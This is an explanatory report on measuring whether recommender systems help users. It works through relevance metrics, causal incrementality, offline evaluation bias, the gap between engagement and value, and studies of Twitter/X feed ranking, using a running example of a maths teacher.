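# How to Tell Whether a Recommender Helps: Measuring Relevance, Advice-Following, Outcomes and Dependence

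## What does a recommender do, and what could it mean for it to succeed?

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that scores many items for a person and shows the few that score highest. The items may be films, songs, news stories, shoes, job openings, courses or health advice. Recommenders grew out of filtering systems of the 1990s, and they now choose much of what people see on social media, streaming services and shopping sites. Unlike a search engine, a recommender can work without a query, so it can show people things they would not know to search for, such as a news event they have not heard of. AI assistants also act as recommenders when they suggest what a person should watch, buy, study or do.

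Whether a recommender succeeds depends on what counts as success. A person may open a recommendation and get nothing from it, or may benefit a lot but would have benefited just as much without the recommendation.

### From catalogue to screen

Most large recommenders gather candidate items, score each one for a particular person, and show the top few. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2024) describes the common design. A fast, deliberately loose filter cuts a catalogue of up to billions of items to a few hundred or a few thousand. A slower model then gives each remaining item a relevance score. Relevance means how well an item fits the person's need, but the score usually predicts whether the person will engage with the item. Many systems then compare the top-scoring items with one another and re-order them so that one subject doesn't fill the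 screen. Operators can also bring in business aims at this stage, such as monetization (*E2E-GRec*, 2025).

The social network X released the code of its "For You" feed in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). X says the feed collects posts from accounts the user follows and from elsewhere on the network, and one model ranks them all.

The score is typically a weighted sum,

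score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …,

where each p is the predicted probability of one kind of response (a click, a share, a long watch) and each w is a weight that the operator chooses. Operators often add other signals, such as the credibility of the source. The weights matter a great deal. Suppose a site gives a click a weight of 1 and a save a weight of 5. Item A has a 30% chance of a click and a 2% chance of a save, so it scores 0.40. Item B, at 20% and 6%, scores 0.50 and comes first. Drop the weight on saves to zero and A comes first. The predictions are the same in both cases.

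Assistants built on language models can follow the same steps. *Retrieval, Scoring, and Decoding Shape Performance and Stability in LLM-based Conversational Recommendation* (2026) describes film experiments in which a program drew a shortlist from a catalogue of 6,924 titles, using the films a person had said they liked or disliked in conversation. A language model then ordered the shortlist and returned ten films. In another condition, the model generated titles without a shortlist, which is probably closer to what happens when someone asks a chatbot for advice.

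Collaborative filtering, the classic way to produce the scores, recommends what people with similar records chose or liked. It needs only a large table of who chose or liked which items, without any information about the items themselves.

The system then logs what it sent and how the person engaged with it, including clicks, plays, purchases, comments, shares and time spent. Stray and colleagues define engagement as behaviour, arising in normal use of a platform, that people think correlates with value to the user, the platform or someone else. High engagement therefore may not indicate value to the user. Operators also run surveys and pay people to label items, but both cost more and yield far less data. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) points out that users now adjust their clicks and views on purpose to steer what the feed shows next, so the logs don't record only natural behaviour.

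### The chain of measurement

Suppose a website for teachers recommends a training module on a maths teacher's home page. The module explains how to open each lesson with a short quiz on last month's work, and she watches it to the end. The following week she tries the quiz with one class, and she keeps using it. By summer her pupils have learned more mathematics than they otherwise would have. A year later, she has a new class that confuses fractions and ratios, and she chooses and applies a suitable technique without a prompt from the site.

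Her story has five links, and a measurement can attach to any of them.

| Link | In the teacher's case | When one can observe it | Who can observe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown | The module appears on her home page | At once | The operator |
| Opened | She clicks and watches | Minutes to hours | The operator |
| Acted on (uptake) | She tries the quiz in class | Days to weeks | The teacher, her pupils, a visiting colleague; the operator only by asking |
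| Outcome reached | Her pupils learn more | A term to a school year | The school, with tests and a comparison group |
| Able to do it without the system (unaided performance) | She picks and applies techniques unprompted | Months to years | The teacher or an observer, at a time when she is not using the site |

These times are rough and specific to this example. With a song, opening the recommendation and acting on it are the same event. *Incremental Recommendation via Causal Models* (Vlontzos, O'Riordan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Spotify credits a stream to a recommendation if it follows within minutes to hours, which Spotify can do using only its own logs. The website can't observe the teacher's lesson, and the school has the test results but probably doesn't know what the site showed her. No single party can observe the whole chain, and the website, which has the most data, observes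 mainly the beginning.

Even whether a recommendation was shown can be uncertain. At Spotify, the number of recommendations the servers send and the number that appear in the app differ by about 30%, because of delays and the way the app draws the screen. An item can also appear on a screen without anyone looking at it.

People who evaluate teacher training met these problems long before recommenders existed. Thomas Guskey's *Does It Make a Difference?* (ASCD, 2002) sets out five levels of evidence: whether participants liked the training, what they learned, whether their school supported the change, whether they used what they had learned, and whether pupils benefited. Success at one level is usually necessary for the next but never sufficient. In Guskey's example, teachers master cooperative learning, but the good training fails because their schools grade pupils against one another. A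 recommender can fail in the same way by making an excellent suggestion that a person's circumstances prevent them from following.

Timing is the main reason evaluators so often stop early. Guskey told the Global Family Research Project that evaluators can find out right after a session whether people liked it and what they learned, but must wait for evidence on the other three levels. Later evidence can also reveal side effects that an evaluator would miss by measuring only the intended outcome. In another of Guskey's examples, teachers adopt new strategies for teaching writing, and their pupils' writing improves more than that of comparable pupils. But the pupils fall behind in mathematics, apparently because the extra writing time came out of mathematics lessons.

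Guskey's levels stop at outcomes for pupils, which may be enough for a workshop, since the teacher works without it once it ends. She can keep using a recommender, however, so good results this year don't show that she could choose a technique on her own. This is the reason for the fifth link, which operators seldom aim for. *From Engagement to Empowerment* (2026) describes most recommenders as tuned for short-term engagement rather than long-term empowerment, a word with several competing definitions.

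### Proxies and preferences

The later links are slow and mostly hard to observe, so operators measure an early one as a proxy, which is an easily measured quantity used in place of one that matters but is hard or slow to measure. Suppose 1,000 teachers see the module, 100 open it, 20 try the quiz and 8 classes learn noticeably more. A livelier title then doubles the openings to 200, but the extra 100 teachers are only curious and none of them tries the quiz, so the number of classes that learn more is still 8. Proxies also tend to become less reliable once people have a reason to raise them. Stray and colleagues give the example of student test scores, which mean something different once they are used to decide who moves up a year, because instructors begin teaching to the test.

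Economists have long distinguished two broad ways to find out what a person wants. A stated preference is what people say they want, or say afterwards that they valued, while a revealed preference is what their behaviour is taken to show they want. The two often differ. *Alignment Revisited* (2025), which applies the distinction to language models, notes that statements tend to reflect ideals, intentions and what sounds respectable, while behaviour reflects context and trade-offs. The maths teacher may tell the site that she wants help with algebra and then, after a bad Thursday, open three modules on classroom discipline. Neither what she said nor what she opened is clearly her real preference.

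*When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compares the interests that 698 news readers had declared with the stories they clicked. The category a reader clicked most was among their declared interests 77% of the time. But the overlap between declared interests and the whole set of most-clicked categories (the number of categories in both lists, divided by the number in either) averaged only 0.23, so the declared interests missed most of the variety in what people clicked.

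A recommender could ask people how much they expect to like something, and there is some evidence that their answers help predict how they will rate it. The film site MovieLens asked its members how they expected to rate films they had not seen. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares 551 of these forecasts, from 277 members, with ratings the members gave at least a day later. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.69 with the later ratings, compared with 0.34 for MovieLens's own predictions and 0.54 to 0.59 for recommenders the researchers trained on the site's data. The members' advantage was smaller when ranking films for a single member. Members put 72% of pairs in the right order and the trained recommenders 64% to 67%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

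However, members ignored 98.8% of the 3 million prompts. The 551 cases come from 26,020 forecasts, so they describe only people who answered, later watched the film and then rated it. A rating is also a stated preference, so the study shows that people can predict what they will say about a film but doesn't show whether watching it was a good use of the evening.

Researchers usually justify recommenders by saying that these systems estimate people's preferences and so help people get what is good for them. In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue that the field has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare relate, and that it relies on economic theories which decades of behavioural research have contradicted. If they are right, better prediction of choices is not by itself evidence that a recommender benefits people.

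### What would have happened anyway

Suppose the teacher's pupils do learn more. Some or all of that gain might have happened without the website, for example if her head of department was about to introduce the same quizzes. The incremental effect of a recommendation is the difference between what happens with it, Y(1), and what would have happened without it, Y(0). Only one of the two happens for any one person, so we have to compare groups.

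The standard tool is a randomised experiment, which technology companies call an A/B test. Software randomly assigns users to version A or version B. Because the groups otherwise differ only by chance, a difference in their averages that is too large to be luck is an effect of the version. The teachers' site could show the module to a random half of the eligible teachers and then compare the pupils of all teachers in each half, including those who never opened it. Comparing teachers who opened it with those who did not would be a mistake, because keen teachers open more modules and may get better results anyway.

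Such tests are cheap and very common online. Kohavi, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale*, report that Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft were running more than 20,000 a year, and that about two-thirds of promising ideas failed to improve the intended measure. Critical metrics often give a first reading within minutes, and the final estimate usually rests on one or two weeks of data. That is long enough to learn whether teachers open a module but far too short to learn whether their pupils know more mathematics, so even a flawless test can concern the wrong link. Kohavi and colleagues name the time horizon as a major difference from medical trials.

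Measuring a recommender's incremental effect instead of counting clicks made a large difference in the one large case with a published estimate for Amazon. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (Sharma, Hofman and Watts, 2015) starts with the example of a shopper who comes for winter gloves, sees a winter hat among the recommendations and clicks on it. A simple count credits the recommender with that click, but the shopper might well have searched for a hat without the recommendation.

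Sharma and colleagues could not turn off Amazon's recommendations, so they looked for products whose traffic suddenly jumped while direct visits to the products recommended beside them stayed nearly flat. In a hypothetical example, a page normally gets 100 visits and 12 clicks on its recommendations, but one day it gets 1,100 visits and 42 clicks. The extra 1,000 visits produced 30 extra clicks, a rate of 3%. Since direct interest in the recommended products had not risen, those extra clicks plausibly happened because of the recommendations. At that rate, the recommendations would cause 3 of the 12 clicks on an ordinary day, or a quarter.

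The real data, from more than 4,000 such jumps in 2013 and 2014, gave about the same result. The rate was roughly 3%, and at least 75% of the clicks would likely have happened anyway. The estimate covers page views, not purchases, and only those from the "Customers who bought this also bought" lists. Popular products and e-books are over-represented, and the requirement of flat demand favours dull recommendations, which lowers the estimate. Still, it implies that recommendations caused about 8% of Amazon's product traffic, compared with 30% by a simple count. Sharma and colleagues note that a randomised experiment on a Latin American shopping site found a 5% to 9% gain in page views.

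Spotify's more recent figures look much more favourable to the recommender, but they need careful interpretation. The company withholds a small share of recommendations at random, and Vlontzos and colleagues used these cases to predict how likely a user is to play something without a recommendation. They then stopped recommending items that the user would probably have found alone. In an A/B test on millions of users, this cut the number of recommendations shown by 7.1%, and listening to recommended content did not fall by a statistically significant amount (the estimate was −0.37%, with a 95% interval from −0.86% to +0.21%). Vlontzos and colleagues infer that the other 93% or so were already incremental, meaning that they led to listening that would not have happened otherwise. That seems too strong. The team set its cut-offs to meet a target for the reduction, so the 7% partly reflects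 their own choice, and the 93% can include recommendations that nobody played, which caused no listening.

### Whose success

This leaves open who is supposed to benefit. *De-centering the (Traditional) User* (Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between the people who receive recommendations, the providers of the items, and the organisation that runs the system. In its example of a hypothetical music service, listeners want enjoyment, wellbeing and perhaps broader taste, the record label wants revenue and exposure, and the service wants revenue and loyal customers. These aims overlap, since a listener who enjoys the music may also keep subscribing. They can also conflict, for instance when the service earns more by favouring famous artists, and lesser-known artists lose their audience as a result. Burke and colleagues found a statement on Spotify's website that commercial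 considerations, including the cost of content, may influence its recommendations, and they say such openness is rare.

The operator usually decides what to measure, and it holds most of the data. *Recommending With, Not For* (2025) identifies access to data and computing resources as a form of power that designers and platforms may have and other participants lack. Unsurprisingly, the most familiar measures serve the operator's purposes best. The rest of this report judges a recommender by whether it benefits users, so a rise in revenue or return visits counts as success only where there is evidence that users are better off for it. The teacher's pupils never use the website, but their learning counts as a benefit to her because it is what she wanted the module for.

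## How is relevance defined and measured?

Recommender researchers took the idea of relevance, and most of their measures, from information retrieval, the study of how to search collections of documents. In a review of research on relevance, Tefko Saracevic (2007) dates the two oldest measures, recall and precision, to 1955. Recall is the share of all the relevant documents in the collection that a search finds. Precision is the share of the documents it finds that are relevant. To calculate either, someone first has to decide which documents are relevant, and there are several defensible ways to decide.

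### From topic to usefulness

The simplest way to judge a document's relevance is to ask whether it is about the right subject. But by 1959 Brian Vickery, an early researcher in the field, was distinguishing relevance to a subject from relevance to a user. Saracevic lists five types of relevance. Suppose the maths teacher types "fractions" into the site's search box because her new class confuses fractions with ratios. The table below applies the five types to her search.

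| Type | What has to fit together | In the teacher's case |
|---|---|---|
| System relevance | The item and the query, by the software's own method | The software ranks a module first because the word "fractions" is in its description |
| Topical relevance | The subjects of the item and the query | The module really is about fractions |
| Cognitive relevance, or pertinence | The item and what the person knows | She can follow it, and it teaches her something new |
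| Situational relevance, or utility | The item and the task | It helps her clear up her pupils' confusion |
| Affective relevance | The item and the person's goals, motives and feelings | It suits her aims, and she is satisfied with it |

Some theorists think an item must be on topic to be useful. Others reply that people often find off-topic items useful. The second view seems closer to the truth for recommenders, which often have no query and so no topic to match. The module on short quizzes doesn't mention fractions, yet it might help her pupils more than any module that does.

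Cooper (1973), in *On selecting a measure of retrieval effectiveness*, argued for measuring usefulness directly. The near-ideal measure would be the user's own estimate of what the results were worth. Part II of the article suggests expressing this in units such as the dollars people would have given up for the chance to use the system. Cooper accepted that collecting such estimates was impractical, and proposed choosing among easier measures by how plausible their simplifying assumptions are. That is still a good rule, and the assumptions behind today's measures are often implausible.

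Soergel (1976), in *Is user satisfaction a hobgoblin?*, replied that the better measure is how much better the person performs the task. Cooper would ask the teacher what the module was worth to her, while Soergel would check whether her lessons improved. The choice of measure also affects how much recall matters. Cooper thought recall meant nothing by itself, but Soergel argued that it is vital in some searches and unimportant or even harmful in many others. A patent lawyer may be delighted with the ten documents a search finds and then lose the case because of an eleventh it missed, whereas someone who wants a song for the drive home doesn't need to find every good one.

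Saracevic (1996) observed in *Relevance reconsidered* that proposals to replace relevance with utility didn't succeed, although they established utility and satisfaction as separate kinds of relevance.

### From judgements to clicks

In information retrieval, a judge can read a document and decide whether it is about copper mining. But a judge can't decide whether a stranger will enjoy a film, so recommender researchers needed answers from the users themselves. At first they used ratings. The recommender predicted how many stars a person would give each film, and researchers scored it by its root mean square error:

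RMSE = √(average of (predicted rating − actual rating)²)

One problem is that people see only the top of the list. It doesn't matter to users whether the software predicts 1.5 or 2.5 stars for a film it will never show, but an accuracy measure can still count the error in full.

Researchers then moved from predicting ratings to predicting which items a person will choose, and adopted ranking measures from information retrieval (described in Jeunen, Potapov and Ustimenko, 2023, *On (Normalised) Discounted Cumulative Gain as an Off-Policy Evaluation Metric*). An item now usually counts as relevant if the person clicked, played or bought it. Such records are plentiful, but they don't include anyone's judgement of whether the item was good for the person.

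Someone has to choose which behaviour or outcome makes a recommendation relevant. A job site could call a vacancy relevant because a person applied for it, got the job or was better off a year later. A health service could call a recommendation relevant only if it improved the patient's health.

### The usual measures, and one list scored twice

Four measures are common, and each requires a ranked list and a set of items that count as relevant. The number of top-ranked items that the evaluator considers is called k.

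- Precision at k = (relevant items in the top k) / k
- Recall at k = (relevant items in the top k) / (all relevant items)
- Mean reciprocal rank = the average, over all users, of 1 / (position of the first relevant item)
- nDCG at k = DCG / IDCG, where DCG = the sum over positions i = 1 to k of gainᵢ / log₂(i + 1)

The last measure, normalised discounted cumulative gain, gives each relevant item a gain of 1 and any other item 0, though evaluators can also use finer grades. It divides each gain by log₂(i + 1), where i is the item's position, because people are less likely to look at items further down. An item in first place keeps its full value, one in second place keeps 63% and one in third place keeps half. The sum of these discounted gains is the DCG. Dividing it by the IDCG, which is the DCG of the best possible ordering, gives a perfect list a score of 1.

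Suppose the site shows the teacher three modules. A has tricks for calming a noisy class, B is about short quizzes, and C is a dry account of why pupils misunderstand fractions. She clicks A and B. If clicks are the labels,

DCG = 1/log₂2 + 1/log₂3 + 0 = 1 + 0.63 = 1.63.

No ordering could do better, so nDCG is 1.0. But suppose B and C are the modules that would help her pupils. The same list then has

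DCG = 0 + 1/log₂3 + 1/log₂4 = 0.63 + 0.5 = 1.13,

and nDCG is 1.13/1.63, or about 0.69.

| Measure | Relevant = she clicked it (A and B) | Relevant = it would help (B and C) |
|---|---|---|
| Precision at 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Recall at 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Reciprocal rank | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| nDCG at 3 | 1.0 | 0.69 |

Both columns use the same list and formulas, and only the label differs. An operator with only click data would get a perfect score and have no reason to move C up. Putting C first would lower the score.

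Jeunen and colleagues proved that dividing DCG by IDCG can reverse the order of two recommenders. Suppose one user has a single relevant item and another has three. Recommender X ranks the first user's item first and gives the second user one relevant item, also ranked first. Recommender Y ranks the first user's item third and gives the second user two relevant items, ranked first and second. Y has the higher average DCG (1.07 against 1.00), but X has the higher average nDCG (0.73 against 0.63). nDCG gives each user equal weight, regardless of how many relevant items they have.

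### What old logs leave out

Researchers mostly calculate these measures offline. They take an old log, hide part of it, train a recommender on the rest and check how highly it ranks the hidden items. This takes few resources and doesn't expose users to poor recommendations. A live experiment may need weeks and millions of users to detect a small effect, according to *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025), so companies use offline tests to discard weak candidates and run live experiments on the few that remain. Most academics have no platform to experiment on, and *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) describes offline evaluation as the dominant approach in research.

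A log records responses only to items that people came across. Suppose the old version of the teachers' site never showed anyone module C. The log then has no clicks on C, so a new recommender that puts C first gets no credit for it, even if C is the best module on the site. Such a test therefore favors a recommender that ranks items much as the old one did.

Exposure bias occurs when earlier recommendations affect what people do and so what the log contains. Popular items gain most from it, because their clicks lead to more exposure, which brings more clicks. *Towards Robust Offline Evaluation* (2025) points out that items that have been in the system longest may also gain, if the system favours them. An item's clicks also depend on which items are shown beside it, which *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) calls competition. For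 example, a decent module gets fewer clicks beside a very popular one than beside a dull one.

There is a partial correction. If one knows how likely the old system was to expose a person to each item, one can weight every logged click by

(expected views under the new recommender) / (expected views under the old one).

If the old system gave an item a 10% chance of a view and the new one would give it 30%, each logged click on that item counts as three. Jeunen and colleagues showed that DCG weighted this way is an unbiased estimate of live results under certain assumptions. On a large recommendation platform, their corrected DCG correlated strongly with live results over time, but nDCG did not.

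However, the assumptions are demanding. One is that a person's response to an item doesn't depend on the other items in the list, which is doubtful if items compete. Another is that the old system gave at least some exposure to everything the new one would show. If it gave an item no exposure, as with module C, there are no clicks to weight.

### Whether offline scores predict anything

Measuring how far ordinary logs distort an evaluation requires data from people who responded to nearly every item. *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand, 2026) uses two datasets that come closer to this than most. In one, 51 MovieLens members rated their interest in seeing films that several recommenders had suggested. In the other, from the short-video platform Kuaishou, 1,411 people watched some or all of almost every video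 in a set of 3,327. For each dataset, the researchers trained about a hundred versions of various recommenders and ranked them twice, by an ordinary offline test and by the fuller data. They compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for reversed orders.

For MovieLens, the agreement was weak. When the aim was to put films of great interest in a list of ten, the best ordinary test reached a τ of 0.29, meaning the rankings agreed on roughly 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The recommender that ranked first on the fuller data ranked 40th on that ordinary test. For Kuaishou, every version of the ordinary test gave a negative τ, from −0.17 to −0.59. One of the best recommenders on the fuller data scored close to zero on the ordinary test.

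I would not expect the Kuaishou reversal to hold everywhere.

Parajuli and colleagues did not isolate its cause, and they treated viewing times as ratings, which may have put some recommenders at a disadvantage. The data also lacked a usable time order, so they could not hold back the most recent views for testing, as they did for films. The agreement on MovieLens, by contrast, may be overstated, because the films that members judged were probably popular. No test design did best throughout. A small lead in an offline test is therefore weak evidence that people would prefer the winner's recommendations. Even the fuller data cover only interest and viewing, so they can't show whether anyone benefited.

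Offline scores predict a live result better when their label matches it. Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, tested this at the online retailer OTTO. They built one model with an adjustable balance between predicting clicks and predicting orders, and randomly assigned customers to five settings of it. The customers saw about 26.5 million recommendations over two weeks in 2024. A setting with 1% higher recall at 20, calculated from past clicks, had a click-through rate about 0.9% higher, but the share of clicks that led to a purchase was about 0.2% lower.

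To predict purchases per click, Wilm and Normann needed a label based on orders. They took the clicked items that the model had ranked in its top 20 and calculated what fraction the customers had also ordered. Multiplying this fraction by recall gave a score that predicted units sold. The settings that favoured clicks sold more units overall, but ranking the five settings by purchases per click would have reversed their order. The experiment compared settings of a single model, so we can't tell from it whether the better of two quite different recommenders would have higher recall.

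### Calls for reform, and wider labels

In 2011 Xavier Amatriain objected that the field treated star ratings as equal steps, as if moving from two stars to three meant the same as moving from four to five. In 2025 Said, Pera and Ekstrand argued in *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* that the measures had changed since then but the logic had not. Researchers still credit a recommender for finding what the person found anyway, but not for finding something better. Said and colleagues cite a review of evaluation research from 2017 to 2022 in which 32% of papers used a single metric and over 70% used three or fewer. Most studies also report a single run, although the random seed can alter the results. Differences in software defaults sometimes change results by more than the improvement a paper claims.

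They want researchers to use more varied data, report their methods in full, count energy use, and admit that preferences are noisy and changeable. They also want researchers to evaluate systems by meaningful outcomes and state explicitly which human goal a system serves. They oppose a new standard metric because they think it would narrow the field. Fuller reporting would make scores easier to reproduce, but a reproducible score can still be based on the wrong label. The requests about outcomes and goals address the label itself, but the paper is least specific about these. It is meant as a provocation and proposes no new measures, though it does mention shared platforms, such as the news service POPROX, where academics can run studies with real readers.

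For *A Multistakeholder Approach to Value-Driven Co-Design of Recommender System Evaluation Metrics* (2025), Atzenhofer-Baumgartner, Vogeler and Kowald held focus groups with 25 experts connected to Monasterium.net, an online archive of more than 685,000 documents, mostly medieval charters. The experts firmly rejected popularity as a sign of relevance. One remarked that a charter nobody had looked at for 150 years might be interesting for that very reason. Another worried that recommendations would perpetuate the interests of scholars from the 19th and early 20th centuries, a form of exposure bias that predates the software. The researchers suggest, among other measures, tracking whether recommended charters turn up in later research. This is close to Soergel's idea of task performance, but it would take years to observe, and they have not yet tried it.

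A more common response is to add other qualities to relevance. Novelty is how unfamiliar the items are to the person, diversity is how much the items in a list differ, and serendipitous items are both unexpected and welcome. Said and colleagues report that such measures are still rare in published work. Evaluators can estimate novelty and diversity from the catalogue and the logs, but a random list would score well on both, so neither can replace a judgement of whether the items are good. Serendipity includes that judgement, which makes it harder to measure. People also want different amounts of serendipity. One researcher in the archive study wanted specific charters and no interesting distractions, while another wanted to be constantly challenged to avoid pursuing the wrong idea.

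## Does engagement show what users value?

Treating clicks, likes and viewing time as signs of value means relying on revealed preference. This often works, since someone who finishes a film probably enjoyed it more than one they switched off after five minutes. But people also carry on with things they would rather stop, and a click counts the same however much the item mattered to the user.

### Two selves, one session

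*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares an operator to a party host whose guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips in a bowl. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that the host will move it out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would be fine.

Their model splits each user into two selves. The impulsive self reacts only to the item in front of it, and if the item appeals, the user goes straight on to the next one. The reflective self looks ahead. It decides whether to open the site at all, and whether to stay whenever the impulsive self isn't hooked. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones. Four quantities describe the situation:

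- v, the value of an average item to the reflective self while it still wants more
- q, the span, which is the probability after each item that the reflective self wants another
- p, the moreishness, which is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self
- W, what the person would gain by spending the time on something else

A session then has two phases. During the first, the reflective self wants to be there. Because it wants another item with probability q each time, this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. Each item brings v and costs W, so the phase is worth (v − W)/(1 − q). Then the person has had enough, but stays for as long as each new item hooks the impulsive self. That adds p/(1 − p) items on average, which bring no benefit and still cost W each. Adding the two phases gives

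session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If the net benefit would be negative, the reflective self doesn't open the site, and both quantities are zero.

Sessions get longer when either q or p rises, but a larger q makes them better, provided items are worth more than the alternative, while a larger p makes them worse. The value of the items, v, doesn't appear in the formula for session length, so it affects only whether the person visits. The table shows some invented cases with W = 1.

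| Feed | v | q | p | Items per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds interest for longer | 2 | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| More tempting | 2 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| As tempting as the user will tolerate | 2 | 0.8 | 0.833 | 10 | 0 |
| Padded | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 4 |

The operator can observe session length but not the user's benefit. If sessions grow from five items to eight, that benefit may be 8 or only 2. Suppose the operator keeps making the feed more tempting because sessions keep getting longer. Sessions peak at ten items, when the user's net benefit is zero. If the feed becomes any more tempting, the user stops visiting, and the operator sees one of its most engaged users suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the only thing that changes is how tempting the feed is, the version with the longest sessions leaves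 the user with a net benefit of exactly zero.

The padded feed harms users without tempting them. It is like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. The reflective self stays willingly because it hasn't yet got what it came for. According to the model, the feed with the longest sessions can differ from the feed that is best for the user only because of temptation or padding.

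Engagement is a good proxy for value if no item is very moreish and all items have roughly equal value. Modules on the teachers' site may meet the first condition, since few people binge on teacher training, but they surely differ in value. If the more gripping items are also more valuable, session length and benefit rise together at first as moreishness increases, then diverge, so an operator should not simply minimise moreishness.

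Because this argument is theoretical, we can't learn from it how often temptation lengthens real sessions. It also assumes that people accurately predict how much a visit will benefit them. But in the model, even an operator that wants only to make users happy goes wrong, because it treats what they do as what they prefer. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest ways to find out more, such as asking people whether they spent longer than they wanted, or inserting a suggested break. If many users leave at the break, they were probably staying on impulse.

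### Engagement without temptation

Engagement can also mislead when users have no inner conflict. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) describes users who always choose the option that is best for them. In each round, the site recommends two items, and the user picks one or does something else. Doing something else is worth 0 on average. Popular items are worth 1 on average to everybody, with some random variation. Niche items are worth much more to some users than to others. Suppose one user in a thousand is a fan who gets 999 from a niche item, while everyone else gets −1. The item's average value across users is then 0.

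If the site shows two popular items, a user chooses one of them 84% of the time. If it replaces one with a niche item, users who aren't fans of that item choose something only 76% of the time. Fans, who are one user in a thousand, would choose something almost every time, a gain of 16 percentage points. The gain can't be larger, however much they love the item, because engagement counts at most one choice per round. When fans are rare enough, the policy that maximises engagement never shows a niche item, so the site never identifies the fans.

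Besbes and colleagues compare this with a policy that starts by offering one item of each type. It keeps offering niche items as long as the user's choices suggest they are a fan, and otherwise switches to popular items. When fans are very rare but very keen, one refusal is enough to show that a user is not a fan, and about nine in ten of the other users refuse in the first round, so the experiment does little harm. With this policy, an operator that cared only about the current round would lose 10.6% of engagement and raise users' total benefit by 29.3%. If each future round counts for 99% as much as the one before it, the engagement loss shrinks to 0.12% and the benefit gain grows to 53.4%.

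The size of that gain comes from the model's assumptions. In the model, the rarer an item's fans are, the more they like it, so nearly all the extra benefit goes to a tiny minority who gain enormously, while most users are very slightly worse off. I would put more weight on how little engagement is lost by learning what users like. Besbes and colleagues also simulated a policy that knew none of the values in advance, with a smoother spread of tastes. Where few users liked niche items, it still raised users' benefit substantially for a small loss of engagement. Including boredom with repeated items, which the model leaves out, would probably strengthen the case for variety.

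### What Twitter users said about their feeds

Both models predict that people may not value what an engagement-based feed selects. Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested this on Twitter, now X, in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). They preregistered the study, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance. Between 11 and 27 February 2023, they recruited 806 people in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts.

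A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person. For comparison, the researchers collected the ten tweets that a chronological feed would have shown, which were the most recent from accounts the person followed. Participants read both sets in a random order and said for each tweet whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it. The chronological feed reflects people's own choices about whom to follow, so if the algorithm's feed is angrier, those choices can't fully explain the anger.

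Overall, people preferred the algorithm's tweets to those in the chronological feed by 0.06 standard deviations (SD), a very small difference. But they liked the algorithm's political tweets less than the chronological feed's, by 0.18 SD. The algorithm's tweets also expressed much more anger (0.47 SD) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (0.24 SD), and they left readers feeling worse about those opponents (0.17 SD).

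Readers felt more anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness with the algorithm's tweets. Milli and colleagues had expected them to feel happier and less angry, because platforms test whether their algorithms keep users coming back.

These results show that engagement and stated preference can differ, particularly in politics, but not that the algorithm made people's feeds worse overall. The data come from a single point in time, and the sample was younger and more Democratic than the Twitter users in a 2020 national survey. People who enjoy political fights might also be unwilling to admit that they want more of them.

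The researchers also built a third feed, in an analysis they had not preregistered, from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of the roughly twenty they had judged. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's and left readers happier, but mostly because it dropped tweets from the reader's political opponents. Attacks on the reader's own side became rarer, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Choosing tweets by what people say they want may therefore give them more of what they already agree with.

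That drawback may be smaller on a real platform. The algorithm had picked about half of the twenty tweets, so there may have been few civil tweets from opponents to choose. When Milli and colleagues broke ties between equally wanted tweets by favouring the less hostile ones, the feed had far less hostility towards opponents and no longer increased exposure to the reader's own side.

### Feeds and people's own values

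Another way to judge a feed is to compare it with what people consider important in life. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for 715 American users of X, who described their values using a standard psychological list of 19, including tradition, caring and security. A browser extension collected their feeds in September and October 2024, and a language model trained on human judgements labelled the values each post expressed. The researchers could then see which values made a post from a followed account more likely to reach the "For You" feed.

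The researchers compared each person's ranking of the values with the feed's, using a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1, like Kendall's τ. The accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. But for the values the algorithm amplified, the average was −0.15 overall, −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. A replication found a similar figure for Democrats (−0.20) and a slightly positive one for Republicans (0.04), so the mismatch is much clearer for Democrats.

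Epstein and colleagues think replies may explain it. The posts people liked or reposted matched their values fairly well, with correlations of 0.22 to 0.41. The posts they replied to hardly matched their values at all, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative (−0.07). People may reply in order to object. Replies were only 6.8% of engagement events, but code that Twitter released in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If the algorithm treats objections as a sign of interest, it will show people more posts they object to, which will bring more replies.

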